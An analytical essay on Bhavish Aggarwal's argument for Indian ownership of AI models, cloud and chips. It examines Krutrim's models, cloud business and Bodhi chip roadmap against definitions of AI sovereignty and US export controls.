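# Bhavish Aggarwal's case for a sovereign Indian AI stack: models, cloud and chips

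## Who Aggarwal is, and what it means to own an AI stack

Bhavish Aggarwal is an Indian entrepreneur who co-founded the ride-hailing company Ola and founded Ola Electric, which makes electric two-wheelers. Since 2023 he has argued that India must own its AI stack, meaning the layers an AI service depends on: the models that produce answers, the cloud that runs them and the chips inside that cloud. He started the company Krutrim to build all three in India.

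Aggarwal comes from Ludhiana, in Punjab, and earned a computer science degree from the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay in 2008. He then spent two years at Microsoft Research India, where he filed two patents and published three papers, according to Sneha TS in *Bold Blueprint For India’s Tech Future*. He got the idea for Ola after a taxi driver renegotiated the fare midway through a ride and then left him on the road. He started the company with Ankit Bhati in 2010, though ThePrint's *Ola founder coins term ‘techno-colonialism’* gives the date as January 2011. Ola Electric followed in 2017. He was still its chairman and managing director in October 2026, when he pledged shares to buy into its new share issue, according to Business Standard's *Bhavish Aggarwal backs Ola Electric rights issue with own 4.32% stake* (2026).

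Krutrim launched in December 2023, six months after Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told an audience in Delhi that a small Indian team with $10 million would find it "hopeless to compete" in training foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. Several Indian founders responded with projects. Krutrim's plan was the broadest, according to Inc42's *Can Bhavish Aggarwal’s Krutrim Take On ChatGPT*. It covered foundation models, cloud infrastructure and chips, but not chip fabrication. In January 2024 the company raised $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion in a round led by the investor Matrix Partners. This made it India's first AI "unicorn", a private start-up worth at least $1 billion, according to The Tribune's *Ola’s Krutrim becomes India’s first AI firm to turn unicorn*. "India has to build its own AI," Aggarwal said in a statement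 that Asian Lite carried, and he promised the country's first complete AI computing stack. The company has since narrowed its ambitions, and by May 2026 it was presenting itself as a cloud services provider, according to Rediff's *How Krutrim Became India's First AI Unicorn* (2026).

### One question, three layers

Suppose a farmer in Uttar Pradesh types a question in Hindi into a phone about when to sow mustard. The phone may do little of the computing. An app sends the text over the mobile network to an AI service, and a reply comes back a few seconds later.

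The reply comes from a model, which is a very large file of numbers plus the software that applies them. Its developers set those numbers earlier, during training, by running the model on enormous amounts of text and adjusting the numbers until it predicted the text well. Answering the farmer is a separate step called inference. The finished model takes in the Hindi sentence as a string of short fragments called tokens and generates a reply one token at a time. The quality of its Hindi depends heavily on the Hindi text used in training, which is why data counts as the raw material of the model layer. The app's owner earns money from the farmer's subscription or from advertisements shown to the farmer, and pays the model's developer, typically a fee per token. Some developers publish their models' numbers for anyone to download, and the app's owner can then run the model without paying that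 fee.

A model runs on servers, which most developers rent from a cloud provider, usually by the hour. *A Primer on Compute* (Gupta and Ranjan, 2024) describes three kinds of equipment in the data centres that house them: servers with chips and memory, storage for the data, and the cables, switches and routers that link them to each other and to users. A data centre also needs cooling and an uninterrupted power supply, and the cloud provider pays for the electricity. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a cluster of 1,024 AI chips needs between 1.57 and 2.35 megawatts, including cooling and other overheads. The estimate is based on a peak draw of 10.2 kilowatts for a single Nvidia server with eight such chips. The American companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead the rental market, followed by the Chinese firms Alibaba and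 Tencent.

The server does its arithmetic on AI accelerators, chips built for the calculations that models consist of. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processors, or GPUs. An ordinary processor works through its tasks in sequence, whereas a GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units working at once. Gupta and Ranjan cite studies in which specialised chips were ten to a thousand times faster and more efficient than ordinary processors for this work. The cloud provider pays the chip's designer, and the designer pays a foundry, a factory that manufactures chips for other companies. Singh and Sengupta (2025) point out in *Sovereign AI* that American firms design most of the advanced AI chips and foundries in Taiwan and South Korea make them. Programs use Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, to run in parallel on its GPUs, so a cloud provider that owns its Nvidia chips still depends on the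 company for software updates.

A rupee from the farmer can therefore go from an Indian app to an American model developer, then to an American cloud company, Nvidia and finally Taiwan. If the app switches to an Indian model on an Indian cloud, the payments for the chip still go abroad. Aggarwal wants full-stack ownership, which means Indian companies would build and own every layer. Krutrim's launch plan included every layer except the foundry.

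### What makes AI sovereign

Aggarwal presents ownership as the way to sovereignty, but the two are different. Sovereign AI is a country's ability to run and govern the AI it relies on under its own law and without another country's permission, though the term has no settled usage. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty’s Definitional Dilemma* (2026) distinguishes a "harder" sense, in which the whole stack is domestic, from a "softer" one, in which a government keeps some strategic control over foreign components. Most countries cannot afford the harder version. The softer one is cheaper and more flexible, but it may give false comfort, because the foreign vendor keeps its leverage. Companies that buy "sovereign" AI often mean something narrower, such as running a model on their own premises.

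Data localisation, a legal requirement to store or process data inside a country, is easily mistaken for sovereignty. India already imposes it on some data, but the requirement applies regardless of who owns the servers. Singh and Sengupta observe that it does not stop a foreign company from managing or accessing the data. It also does not determine who controls the model. The record of the farmer's question could be stored in Mumbai while the system that answered it remained entirely under foreign control.

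Hosting the cloud inside the country goes further, since the computation stays at home along with the data. India's data centre policy of 2020 treats domestic hosting as a matter of national interest. But foreign companies often run the data centres. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the total investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of investment was 56%. These figures are rough, partly because the paper uses investment as a proxy for computing capacity. The researchers also could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, so the true American share may well be higher.

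Economic self-sufficiency is a much more demanding standard, and no country meets it. According to Brookings (2026), no country can fully separate from the global foundations of AI, which include research collaborations, supply chains, networks and stores of data. The United States buys critical minerals abroad for its chips, China relies on American semiconductor technology, and the European Union relies on American clouds. A definition of sovereign AI that excluded all three would be of little use. Stanford HAI proposes a more workable definition, in which a country is sovereign to the extent that it can choose its dependencies and rearrange them when it needs to. By that definition, India could pay foreign firms a great deal for AI and still control it. It could also earn a great deal from data centres that are subject to foreign law, which would limit its control over them.

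### The four pillars

Singh and Sengupta, who work at the consultancy Accenture but write in a personal capacity, divide sovereignty into four pillars. The first is data, which covers the ownership, governance and curation of what goes into a model. The second is compute, the processing capacity for training and inference, which includes both the cloud and the chips. The third is control over the models. The fourth is norms, the degree to which AI systems embody local languages, values and cultural priorities. Aggarwal's stack has no separate layer for norms, but he cares about them. At Krutrim's launch, he complained that Western ideas dominated the debate on AI safety and promised an Indian approach.

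Each pillar gets a score between 0 and 1, and a country's sovereignty S is the weighted sum of the four:

S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N

The weights add up to 1 and express what a government cares about. Spending an amount x on data, compute or norms raises that pillar's score to 1 − e^(−ax), a curve that climbs steeply at first and then flattens. The constant a is higher in countries that turn money into capacity efficiently. Models follow the same curve but get an extra term, with the total capped at 1:

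M = 1 − e^(−a_M·x_M) + θ·D·C

θ measures how much data and compute reinforce each other. If θ is 0.4, an illustrative value, a country that scores 0.5 on both data and compute gains 0.1 on models. A country with a perfect data score and no compute gains nothing, because the product is zero. Rich data alone therefore does not give a country control over models, which is one reason to build the layers together.

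It says less about who should own them. Singh and Sengupta go on to let the government choose a level of openness to foreign partners, O, between 0 (complete isolation) and 1. Benefits rise with openness but tail off, while exposure to foreign pressure rises in a straight line. The best level is

O* = (1 − α)g/(λp) − 1/k

or the nearer end of the range where the formula gives a value outside it. A government that puts more weight on sovereignty (α), worries more about risk (λ) or faces a higher cost of exposure (p) should be less open. Larger benefits from collaboration (g), or benefits that arrive sooner (k), push the other way. The authors conclude that most countries should settle somewhere in the middle, in what they call managed interdependence. That may be right, but the algebra does not establish it. The formula permits either extreme, and they estimate none of g, k, p or λ.

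For India they find footholds in data and compute, the latter partly through the government's IndiaAI Mission, some momentum in norms, and a weaker position in models. But the score is a weighted sum, so good marks for data, models and norms can make up for a zero in compute. In practice every layer is needed, and without compute the farmer gets no answer. For anyone worried mainly about a sudden cut-off, it is safer to examine the layers one at a time.

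### Four questions for any layer

Sovereignty over an AI stack involves four questions: where is it, who owns it, who can switch it off or read the data, and who can stop resupply? The first two are largely legal questions. A state can claim authority over what happens on its territory and over its own companies when they operate abroad, so two governments may have a legal claim on the same building. Richardson and colleagues caution that a claim alone does not give a state control, which depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between the states.

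The third question is about practical control. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, distinguishes legal sovereignty, which rests on jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to observe a system, make decisions about it and carry them out. This difference mattered for Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner backed by the Russian company Rosneft, in July 2025, when the American company Microsoft stopped serving it because of European Union sanctions. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, complaining that it could not properly access its own data or tools it had fully paid for, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). Microsoft restored all services just before the hearing, as Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025) reported.

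Supply dependence, which means relying on a foreign firm or government for the next chip, licence or software update, takes effect more slowly. If shipments stop, the operator can keep running the chips it has, but it cannot expand, and in time its equipment falls behind. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) give the example of Kazakhstan, which waited a long time for its first supercomputer because of American export controls on Nvidia's chips.

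Now suppose the farmer's question goes to a data centre in Mumbai that belongs to an American cloud company and is full of Nvidia accelerators. Because the data centre is in India, Indian law applies to it and it satisfies a localisation rule. But *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026) explains that a US statute, the CLOUD Act, lets American authorities compel the owner to disclose data in its control wherever the data are stored. The owner can also suspend the service. Some technical safeguards help with the risk of disclosure. Microsoft, for example, offers a cloud whose customers keep the encryption keys elsewhere, so Microsoft cannot read what they store, though it can still turn off the machines. Nvidia, its foundry and the US government decide whether the data centre can get more chips.

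So the building is in India but American-owned, and its future depends partly on Taiwan. If an Indian company bought it, the second answer and much of the third would change, but not the fourth. Only an alternative source of accelerators would change that, and the chips in Aggarwal's plan are meant to provide one.

### The argument in outline

Aggarwal has made his case in interviews, speeches and company statements over several years. In July 2024 he told the news agency ANI that India was suffering "techno-colonialism", his name for exporting Indian data and buying back the AI made from it, and that "companies like Krutrim need to exist". A year later he urged an audience in Ahmedabad to think like "builders, not buyers". Complaints about data and language carry the case for Indian models, while the fear of a cut-off carries the case for an Indian cloud and Indian chips. Set out in order,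 the argument runs:

1. India produces much of the world's data.
2. Foreign firms turn that data into AI and sell it back to India.
3. Foreign models serve Indian languages and values poorly.
4. Foreign firms and governments can cap or withdraw the compute that India uses.
5. Therefore India must own its models, cloud and chips, and companies like Krutrim should build them.

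## The argument from data and language, and the models built on it

Aggarwal set out his case about data in the July 2024 interview with ANI, which ThePrint carried. He said India produces 20% of the world's data but stores only a tenth of it. The rest, he said, goes to data centres abroad, most of which belong to big technology companies. Those companies process it into AI and sell the AI to Indians in dollars. He compared India's export of data and import of AI with the trade of the East India Company, the British firm that came to rule much of India. "They used to export cotton and bring clothes from abroad," he said.

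### The cotton analogy

Aggarwal inferred the 20% from India's share of the world's population, which Krutrim's own researchers put at 18%, and cited no measurement. The inference works only if Indians produce at least as much data per head as everyone else. Aggarwal thinks they produce more, because they are young. But Kallappa, Kamble and colleagues (2025) point out in *Krutrim LLM*, their paper on the company's first model, that access to digital technology varies widely with income in India, and people who are rarely online produce little data. Aggarwal gave no source for the 90% either. It is plausible for some services, such as Facebook, whose largest group of users in 2019 was Indian and which kept their data in Europe and North America. But that example does not give a figure for the whole country.

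The volume of data is also a poor guide to how much a language model can learn from it. Hours of video may contain very little usable Tamil text. In his August 2025 talk in Ahmedabad, Aggarwal himself said that India had limited public training data in its own languages and that his company was creating datasets "out of thin air", as Sneha TS reported. This is compatible with India having a lot of data, since a country can have plenty of payment records and video and still be short of written Punjabi, but the shortage matters more for a language model.

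The step from storing data abroad to training models on it is weaker still. A photograph on a server in Virginia has not necessarily been used to train a model. Developers of language models rely heavily on public web pages, which they can copy just as easily from a server in Mumbai. Krutrim used such pages too. Kallappa and colleagues describe gathering 2 trillion tokens by web scraping, with material from Wikipedia, books and PubMed, an American database of medical research. People outside India wrote much of that text, so by Aggarwal's reasoning India imported this raw material without paying for it.

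It could do so because data, unlike cotton, isn't used up in processing. A web page is still available after a thousand companies have copied it, but no Indian weaver could use a bale that a Lancashire mill had already spun. The analogy still supports a complaint about who earns the money and learns the skills when the processing happens abroad. That complaint is reasonable, and it is stronger for data that platforms keep to themselves, such as search histories, because Indian competitors can't get it. But a government could respond by requiring platforms to share data, or by supporting Indian firms that process it, without Indian companies having to own every layer of the stack.

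### Foreign ownership or extraction

Indian politicians and businessmen were making this argument well before Aggarwal. In 2018 Mukesh Ambani, the chairman of the conglomerate Reliance Industries, said that "data colonisation is as bad as the older colonisation". A draft government policy of 2019 compared the country's data to a coal mine to which foreigners have no claim. Mishra, in *Data as a national asset* (2024), objects that this rhetoric criticises companies for being foreign but not for their business model. It still treats data as a resource for companies to extract from people and sell, and an Indian company that does this treats its users much as Google does. A company's nationality can also be unclear. Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought a tenth of Reliance's telecoms business in 2020, and foreign investors took 34% in all.

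Mishra was writing about the government and Reliance, but the objection also applies to Krutrim. Aggarwal could reply that an Indian company is at least subject to Indian courts and pays Indian taxes. That is a fair defence of sovereignty, but it does little for the person whose data the company takes. Mishra prefers arrangements that give communities a say, such as those of JalJeevika, an Indian non-profit that works with fish farmers. Its agents are local residents who explain the terms to farmers before the farmers sign up.

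In the ANI interview, Aggarwal argued that data should belong to the people who create it, and that India should encourage them to share it openly in ways that protect their privacy. He said the resulting public pool could train "the largest intelligence possible". He modelled the idea on India's digital public infrastructure, shared systems on which many companies can build services. These include UPI, an instant payments system owned by a non-profit that the central bank and the banks' association set up, and ONDC, an open network for online commerce.

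These proposals only partly fit a privately owned stack. Private companies can compete on public infrastructure, and Mishra shows that they also helped to build it, sometimes through a volunteer body not subject to the transparency rules that bind a ministry. But a public pool of data is open to OpenAI as well as to Krutrim, and if creators own their data, they can license it to the highest bidder, who may well be American. Aggarwal suggested that technology companies should strike deals with Indian publishers, as they do with publishers elsewhere. Such deals would still send the data abroad, but with consent and for a fee, which would answer much of his complaint without any Indian model.

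Krutrim's own practice was more conventional. Das (2023) reported in *Ola CEO unveils AI model Krutrim, but details sketchy* that the company did not clearly disclose where its first model's training data came from when it launched the model. The later paper explains how the team scraped and cleaned the text, but its account of data collection does not mention asking the writers for permission or paying them. Krutrim did publish its models for download, which partly provides the openness Aggarwal had called for.

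### One per cent of the web

The argument from language is stronger. Kallappa and colleagues report that Indian languages make up about 1% of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use to train models. India has 18% of the world's population, though comparing the two figures overstates the gap a little because Indians also write a great deal in English. But only around 10% of Indians speak English, according to Dhupar's Nvidia article *India Enterprises Serve Over a Billion Local Language Speakers*. Training a model mainly on English text gives it less information about other languages and the places where people speak them.

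It will also process those languages less efficiently. Before a model can handle a sentence, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Developers often build this vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts with very small units, such as single characters. It joins the two units that most often appear side by side in a sample of text into a new token, then repeats this many thousands of times. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens while Hindi words stay split into pieces.

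Suppose English needs 1.3 tokens per word and Hindi needs 4. A 100-word answer then takes 130 tokens in English and 400 in Hindi, so the Hindi answer takes about three times as long to generate and costs the app's owner about three times as much. Hindi also fills the context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once, faster than English does. A window of 4,096 tokens, the size in Krutrim's first model, would hold about 3,150 English words but only 1,024 Hindi ones. Krutrim's team therefore trained a new tokenizer on English and Indian text, though they did not report how many tokens per word it saved.

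All this is a good reason to train models on more Indian text, but it does not show that the developer has to be Indian. Nvidia has released a small Hindi model trained on real and synthetic Hindi and an equal amount of English. The Indian company Tech Mahindra then used it to build a model for Hindi and dozens of its dialects. Indian ownership becomes necessary only if foreign developers neglect Indian languages and Indian companies cannot adapt the models those developers publish.

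### Krutrim-1

Krutrim trained its first model, Krutrim-1, in 2023 and opened it to the public early in 2024. It had 7 billion parameters, the values adjusted during training, and its training data contained 2 trillion tokens, including hundreds of billions in Indian languages.

One can estimate the computing involved. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it:

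6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²²

Kallappa and colleagues round this to 10²³. An H100, the Nvidia chip they used, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training. At 40% of that speed, the job takes about 58,000 chip-hours, or 69,000 with the rounded figure. A cluster of 1,024 chips would finish in under three days. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip-hour, this would cost less than $175,000, excluding salaries, data and failed runs.

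So a small Indian team could train a foundation model for far less than the $10 million in Altman's "hopeless" remark of 2023, but Altman was talking about competing with leading developers. Those developers rarely publish how much computing their newest models took, so the comparison here uses an older one. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. The same formula gives over 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than 400 times the total for Krutrim-1. The frontier training runs of 2026 are almost certainly larger.

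In English, Krutrim-1 roughly matched the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023. It scored higher on 10 of 16 tasks and averaged 0.57 against 0.55. Kallappa and colleagues left out the newer Llama 3 and Mistral 7B because those had used much more computing and data. This made the comparison a fair test of the team's skill, but someone choosing a model would have wanted to see the newer models included.

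The results in Indian languages look much better, but some of them are unreliable. On IndicCOPA, a test of cause and effect, Krutrim-1 scored between 0.83 and 0.89 depending on the language, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 between 0.70 and 0.77. These are BERTScores, which measure how close a model's wording is in meaning to a reference answer. The test asks which of two options is more plausible, so a wrong answer can still resemble the right one. When Krutrim later measured accuracy on the same test, Krutrim-1 got 0.51, and guessing would get about 0.50. The paper also probably contains a copying error, because it gives GPT-3.5 the same seven scores for translation as for recognising paraphrases, although the two tests use different measures.

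The model also gave false answers to around 33% of factual questions after its basic training in following instructions. The team trained it further to answer only from sources supplied to it, to point out mistaken assumptions in a question and to decline when the sources held no answer. They also connected it to web search. On a separate set of real users' questions, the error rate fell from 18.9% in the launch version to 7.5%, compared with 19.2% and 6.1% for two leading search assistants that the researchers did not name. However, the model's answers now depended on what the search found. Krutrim later admitted that its first model sometimes claimed other AI labs had built it, which the company blamed partly on the amount of machine-written text on the web.

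### Krutrim-2 and its foreign base

Krutrim-2, which the company trained between December 2024 and January 2025, has 12 billion parameters and a context window of 128,000 tokens. It covers English and 22 Indian languages. Krutrim called it "best-in-class" for Indian languages and published the scores below. Most of the scores measure accuracy, but the translation score measures overlap with a reference translation.

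| Test | Krutrim-1 (7B) | Mistral NeMo (12B) | Krutrim-2 (12B) | Llama 3.3 (70B) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Indian languages | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Cause and effect, Indian languages | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Logical inference, Indian languages | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Translation from English (IN22) | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
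| General knowledge, English | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| School mathematics, English | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

This was a large improvement on Krutrim-1, and it brought the model close to one almost six times its size on several tasks. But OpenAI's GPT-4o beat Krutrim-2 on eight of the ten Indian-language tests, tied on one and lost on one. Krutrim objected, with some justification, that these tests are translated from English and miss much of Indian culture, so it built its own set, BharatBench. GPT-4o won five of the seven tasks there as well. Krutrim-2 did come first in a blind comparison by human judges, though Krutrim ran that comparison itself. Krutrim's figures also need some caution, because the model card gives Krutrim-2 a score of 0.73 for following instructions, while another Krutrim page gives 0.56 for the same test.

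Krutrim describes Krutrim-2 as "built on" the architecture of Mistral NeMo, an open model by Nvidia and the French company Mistral. An architecture is only a design, so a company can copy it and train a model from scratch. It can also download the finished model's weights, the numbers set during training, and continue training from there, which is much cheaper. Krutrim writes of "pre-training" Krutrim-2 but does not say which weights it started with. Dhupar wrote in 2024 that the company was developing its model "using Mistral NeMo 12B", which suggests that it started from the finished model.

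The scores are consistent with that reading but don't prove it. Krutrim-2 is far better than Mistral NeMo at most of the Indian-language tasks and slightly worse at English general knowledge and mathematics. Models often lose some old skills when they are trained further on new material, but a model trained from scratch on less English text could show the same pattern.

If Krutrim did start from Mistral's weights, Aggarwal could not call the model wholly Indian-built, but the harm to sovereignty would be smaller. Once Krutrim had the weights on its own servers, neither Mistral nor Nvidia could switch the model off. Krutrim would depend on foreign developers only for the next base model, and even then it could keep using the old one. The same reasoning applies to the Chinese model DeepSeek, which Krutrim tested on its servers in early 2025.

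How much India needs such models now depends on how well the leading foreign ones handle its languages. Krutrim's comparisons include no models from after 2024. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Recognition and Assessment in Multiple Indian Languages*, or *BHRAM-IL* (2025), covers Krutrim-2 and newer foreign models, but only open ones with at most 27 billion parameters. These include the Chinese model Qwen3, which was also trained on Indian languages. Neither comparison includes a leading model of 2026, but GPT-4o was already ahead in early 2025, and its successors are unlikely to be worse. The claim that foreign models serve Indian languages poorly was fair in 2023 but is now doubtful as a general claim, though they may still serve the smaller languages badly.

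### Krutrim 3 and Kruti

Krutrim responded to the gap in 2025 by announcing a much larger model, Krutrim 3, with 700 billion parameters, which it planned to develop with the Chinese computer maker Lenovo. Navendu Agarwal, the Ola group's chief information officer, called the model "an answer from India to show that we can build the best", according to Vishwakarma in *Bhavish Aggarwal's AI startup Krutrim partners with Lenovo*.

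A common rule of thumb calls for about 20 training tokens per parameter, or 14 trillion for a model of this size. If every parameter is active for every token, training takes about 5.9 × 10²⁵ operations, 700 times the total for Krutrim-1. The cluster of 1,024 H100s that could train Krutrim-1 in under three days would need four and a half years. Using only some of the parameters for each token would greatly reduce the computation, but Krutrim would still have needed far more chips and money. It was still working on the model in September 2025, when Bhushan (2025), in *Krutrim’s Layoffs Cloud the Future of Its Next AI Model Launch*, reported that staff cuts might jeopardise the release.

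Many of those cuts affected people who worked on language. Krutrim had employed nearly 600 people in its linguistics team, and in July 2025 it dismissed more than 100 staff, mostly from that team, according to Outlook Business' *Bhavish Aggarwal's Krutrim Lays Off Over 100 Employees Amid Slow Traction*. About 50 more left in September, including transcribers of Bengali, Malayalam and Punjabi. The company said they had completed the current phase of a data-labelling project, which may be true, but these workers could supply language data that the web lacked.

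In June 2025 Krutrim launched Kruti, a consumer assistant that worked by voice or text in 13 Indian languages. According to Krutrim's *Say hello to Kruti*, a user could say "book me a cab home" and Kruti would order an Ola. It could also order food and pay bills. Although Kruti was the company's flagship product, it ran on open-source models as well as Krutrim-2.

Few people used Kruti. Bhushan cites an estimate of 270,000 downloads by September 2025. ChatGPT had more than 110 million users in India that month, according to Outlook Business' *Ola's Krutrim in Crisis*. This suggests that millions of Indians found a foreign assistant worth using, and that Kruti's languages and its link to Ola were not enough to win many of them over. The figure is poor evidence about the quality of ChatGPT's Hindi, because those users may have been writing mostly in English. Other developers also showed little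 interest in Krutrim's models. In November 2026, the page for Krutrim-2 on the Indian government's model repository showed 33 downloads.

Kruti disappeared from the app stores and the web in April 2026, according to Chaubey's *Ola Krutrim AI Assistant ‘Kruti’ Goes Offline Across Platforms, Raises Concerns* (2026). A notice on Ola's website promised the service would "return soon", Outlook Business reported in *Bhavish Aggarwal’s AI Bet Hits Another Snag as Kruti Goes Offline*. By early May the company had moved away from building its own language models, according to Entrepreneur India's *Krutrim Shifts to AI Cloud, Reports INR 300 Cr Revenue in FY26* (2026).

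## Compute independence: Krutrim's cloud and the Bodhi chip plans

Aggarwal called it a "unique irony" that Indian engineers do some of the design work for every chip in the world and yet "we have no Indian chip". He was speaking to the news agency PTI in 2024, in an interview carried in Outlook Business' *Unique Irony, India Design Imprint in Every Chip But No India Chip*. Both halves are exaggerated. "Every chip" can hardly be literally true, and IIT Madras had already designed a family of processors called Shakti. But no Indian company was selling an AI accelerator to rival Nvidia's, and many Indian chip designers did work for foreign firms. Krutrim recruited from them. In 2023 it bought Bodhi Computing, a Bengaluru start-up that former Intel engineers had founded, according to Sil, in *Can Bhavish Aggarwal Drag Ola Krutrim Out Of The Rut?*

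An Indian chip design would keep more of the income and expertise in India. It would not necessarily protect the country from a cut-off in supply, which became a pressing concern in early 2025, when the United States moved to ration AI chips.

### The American quota

Navendu Agarwal, the Ola group's chief information officer, said at a Krutrim event that India faced "an embargo on chip imports". He said the country could import no more than 50,800 to 70,000 GPUs in the year from May 2025. Krutrim concluded that it was "crucial for us to act now", according to Outlook Business' *Ola Krutrim Tests In-House AI Chip ‘Bodhi’ for Inferencing, Plans Training Upgrade*.

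The US Commerce Department published the rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, in January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency. It limited India's chip imports but did not ban them. Close allies could buy freely, China could buy almost nothing, and India fell into a large group in between, where each country could import computing power equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips up to the end of 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards the limit, and neither did data centres built by approved American cloud companies. Microsoft or Amazon could therefore have kept expanding in India, while Indian-owned clouds would have shared the quota unless they won their own approval. This gave Aggarwal a good argument, because access to chips depended partly on the owner's nationality.

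The quota never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department under Donald Trump announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The older export controls, aimed mainly at China, stayed in force and set no quota for India. The announcement removed the deadline Aggarwal had warned about, but the reason for his warning remained, because one American administration had set the limit and the next had dropped it four months later, and India had no say in either decision.

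### Krutrim's cloud and its suppliers

Krutrim Cloud rents out GPUs and virtual machines (parts of a server that act as separate computers), and charges customers to use the models it hosts. The company sold it on price as well as sovereignty. At a conference in August 2025, Agarwal said that American cloud companies charged more for GPUs than the Indian market could afford. He added that geopolitical tension could limit access to Western technology and affect facilities such as oil plants, according to Computer Weekly's *Ola’s Krutrim builds ‘AI-first’ sovereign cloud for India*. Microsoft had suspended its services to the refiner Nayara weeks earlier.

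Ola was the first large customer of Krutrim's cloud. In 2024 LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, referred to Aggarwal as "they" instead of "he". He accused it of trying to "impose a political ideology" and announced that Ola would leave Microsoft's cloud, Azure, for Krutrim's. He also invited other Indian companies to follow, as Outlook Business recounted. Critics pointed out that the quarrel came just as his own company was launching a cloud service, according to Data Center Dynamics. The episode is weak evidence of the danger of being cut off, since Aggarwal ended the relationship himself. The move may have taken longer than he implied. Data Center Dynamics listed Ola's ride-hailing business among the cloud's users in 2024, but Sil wrote in May 2026 that it was expected to migrate.

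In January 2025 Krutrim began hosting models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Ganguly reports in *"India Can’t Be Left Behind," Bhavish Aggarwal’s AI Startup ‘Krutrim’ Deploys DeepSeek* that Aggarwal announced they were running on Indian servers "with the lowest pricing in the world". This was useful for privacy, because people who use DeepSeek's own app send their questions to a company under Chinese law, while customers of Krutrim's version could keep theirs in India. Microsoft and Amazon had announced a day earlier that they would host DeepSeek's models too, but Krutrim's version differed in that an Indian company ran the servers.

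Those servers depend on American hardware. Krutrim trained its first model on Nvidia H100s, and Shah's *Krutrim Shifts to AI Cloud, Reports First Profit Amid Ola Funding* says the company claims a partnership for India's first supercomputer based on Nvidia's GB200. The GB200 combines two Nvidia GPUs with an Nvidia CPU, so one company supplies both types of processor.

Krutrim chose Cloudera, an American software company, for its data platform. Ola has more than a million scooters on the road that generate data every five seconds. Agarwal said the group uses such data to link accidents to manufacturing faults or a battery's charging history. Cloudera (2025) announced that its software would run this kind of analysis for Ola on Krutrim's cloud, and that other customers would soon be able to use it. Cloudera's consultants were also working with Ola on data quality and governance.

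Krutrim's cloud does well on two of the four sovereignty questions, location and ownership, because its servers are in India and the company is Indian. It does fairly well on practical control, because its own staff run the machines and it has no American owner subject to the US CLOUD Act, although Cloudera's consultants may see some data if they work on live systems. It does little better than an American cloud in Mumbai on resupply, because it needs Nvidia's chips, and it also relies on Cloudera for software updates.

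This makes the company's May 2026 announcement hard to accept as written. Krutrim (2026) described its cloud as "built entirely in-house" and running "without external dependencies". That cannot be true of the chips, and it can be true of the data platform only if Krutrim has replaced Cloudera since August 2025. The most generous reading is that Krutrim's engineers wrote the software that allocates servers to customers, so the company does not license a cloud platform from abroad. That would be a real advantage, because the supplier of such a platform may be able to disrupt the whole service.

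The dependence on Nvidia would have grown with the cloud. In 2024 Aggarwal planned to expand Krutrim's data centres from 20 megawatts to 1 gigawatt, Data Center Dynamics reported. The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, xAI's Colossus 2, had an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The figures may not be quite comparable, because Krutrim's may have included cooling.

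By Syed and colleagues' estimate of power use, 20 megawatts supports roughly 9,000 to 13,000 chips, and a gigawatt supports 440,000 to 650,000, about nine to thirteen times the proposed American quota for all of India. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips alone for a gigawatt would cost at least $13 billion. Aggarwal had announced an investment of Rs 2,000 crore, or about $230 million, and a commitment to raise Rs 10,000 crore by the end of 2025. Outlook Business reported that the larger sum had not materialised by January 2026.

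### The chip roadmap

Aggarwal announced three families of chips in August 2024, at Ola's annual launch event. Bodhi was for large AI models, Sarv for general computing and Ojas for devices, probably including Ola's next electric vehicles. The first chips were due by 2026, starting with Bodhi 1 for inference. He claimed Bodhi 2 would follow in 2028 and handle models of 10 trillion parameters. Even at one byte per parameter, such a model takes up 10 terabytes, the combined memory of 125 H100s, so he must have meant a large cluster of Bodhi 2 chips.

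Aggarwal admitted that the project was a "moonshot" and "a risky endeavour". The schedule was short. By comparison, China's Baidu started work on AI chips in 2011 and unveiled its first, Kunlun 1, in 2018, according to TrendForce's *India’s First AI Chip, Developed by Ola, Reportedly to Hit the Market*.

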